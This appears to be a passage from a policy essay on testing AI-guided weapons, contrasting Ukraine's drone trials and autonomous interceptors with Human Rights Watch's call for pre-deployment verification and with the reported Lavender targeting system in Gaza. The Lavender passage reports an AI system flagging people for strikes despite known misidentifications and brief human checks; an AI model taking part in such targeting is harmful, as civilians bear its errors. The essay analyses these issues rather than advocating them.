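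A proving ground is better for measuring wrong identifications because the testers know what every object is. In September 2026, the ministry and Brave1 held a large trial of drones that guide themselves onto moving ground targets, partly to speed up purchasing, according to the Ukrainian news report *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (Центр журналистских расследований, 2026). In a trial like this, testers could include ambulances, tractors and people with their hands up, and count how often the drones target them. The army could also use shadow running at the front and have analysts examine cases where the software and the pilots disagreed.

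### Testing that lags behind use

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations in June, argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so that "the battlefield has become a testing ground". Its main objection is that the laws of war require an attacker to verify targets and limit harm to civilians, which is possible only if the attacker can foresee how its weapon will behave. By this reasoning, an army that uses a system it doesn't understand is breaking the law even if no civilian gets hurt, and withdrawing the system after it fails is not enough.

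Human Rights Watch welcomes improving AI systems through experience, but not as a substitute for finding out how they behave before using them on real people. It also warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another, as the difference between the front line and the city shows. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have safeguards in place.

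Elena Davlikanova, writing for CEPA, draws the opposite conclusion. She accepts that accountability and target verification are unsettled, but sees this as a reason to write rules while armies are using the technology. A moratorium would certainly harm Ukraine more than a country at peace, and Russia might ignore it. But her argument doesn't justify skipping tests that take days on a proving ground and would barely delay Ukraine's three-month cycle.

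Human Rights Watch concedes that simulations and trials can give only a partial picture of an AI system. Some uncertainty will therefore remain when an army first uses the system, but the army can limit the damage by choosing that use carefully. Ukraine has partly done this by starting the Dataroom with aerial targets. According to CSIS, humans still made the decision to attack at the end of 2024. The defence ministry reports that new interceptors have since begun destroying Shahed drones autonomously. Removing human control is much easier to defend for these interceptors than for attacks on infantry, because a soldier may be trying to surrender.

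### The contrast with Gaza

Palestinians in Gaza had no part in Israel's decisions about military AI, and no one negotiated a benefit for them in return. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that reportedly named tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often checking only that the target was male, although they knew some of the identifications were wrong.

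The Israeli military rejected this account in April 2024. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is largely about how thorough those checks were. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected would do much to settle it.

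Ukraine doesn't have the consent of people in Russia, just as no state has the consent of the people it attacks. But many of the mistakes made by a weapon used in Ukraine will hurt Ukrainians, so their government has a strong reason to look for those mistakes. When nearly all of a system's mistakes harm the other side's civilians, the army using it has much less reason to count them, so outside investigators need access to its records and to the places it struck.
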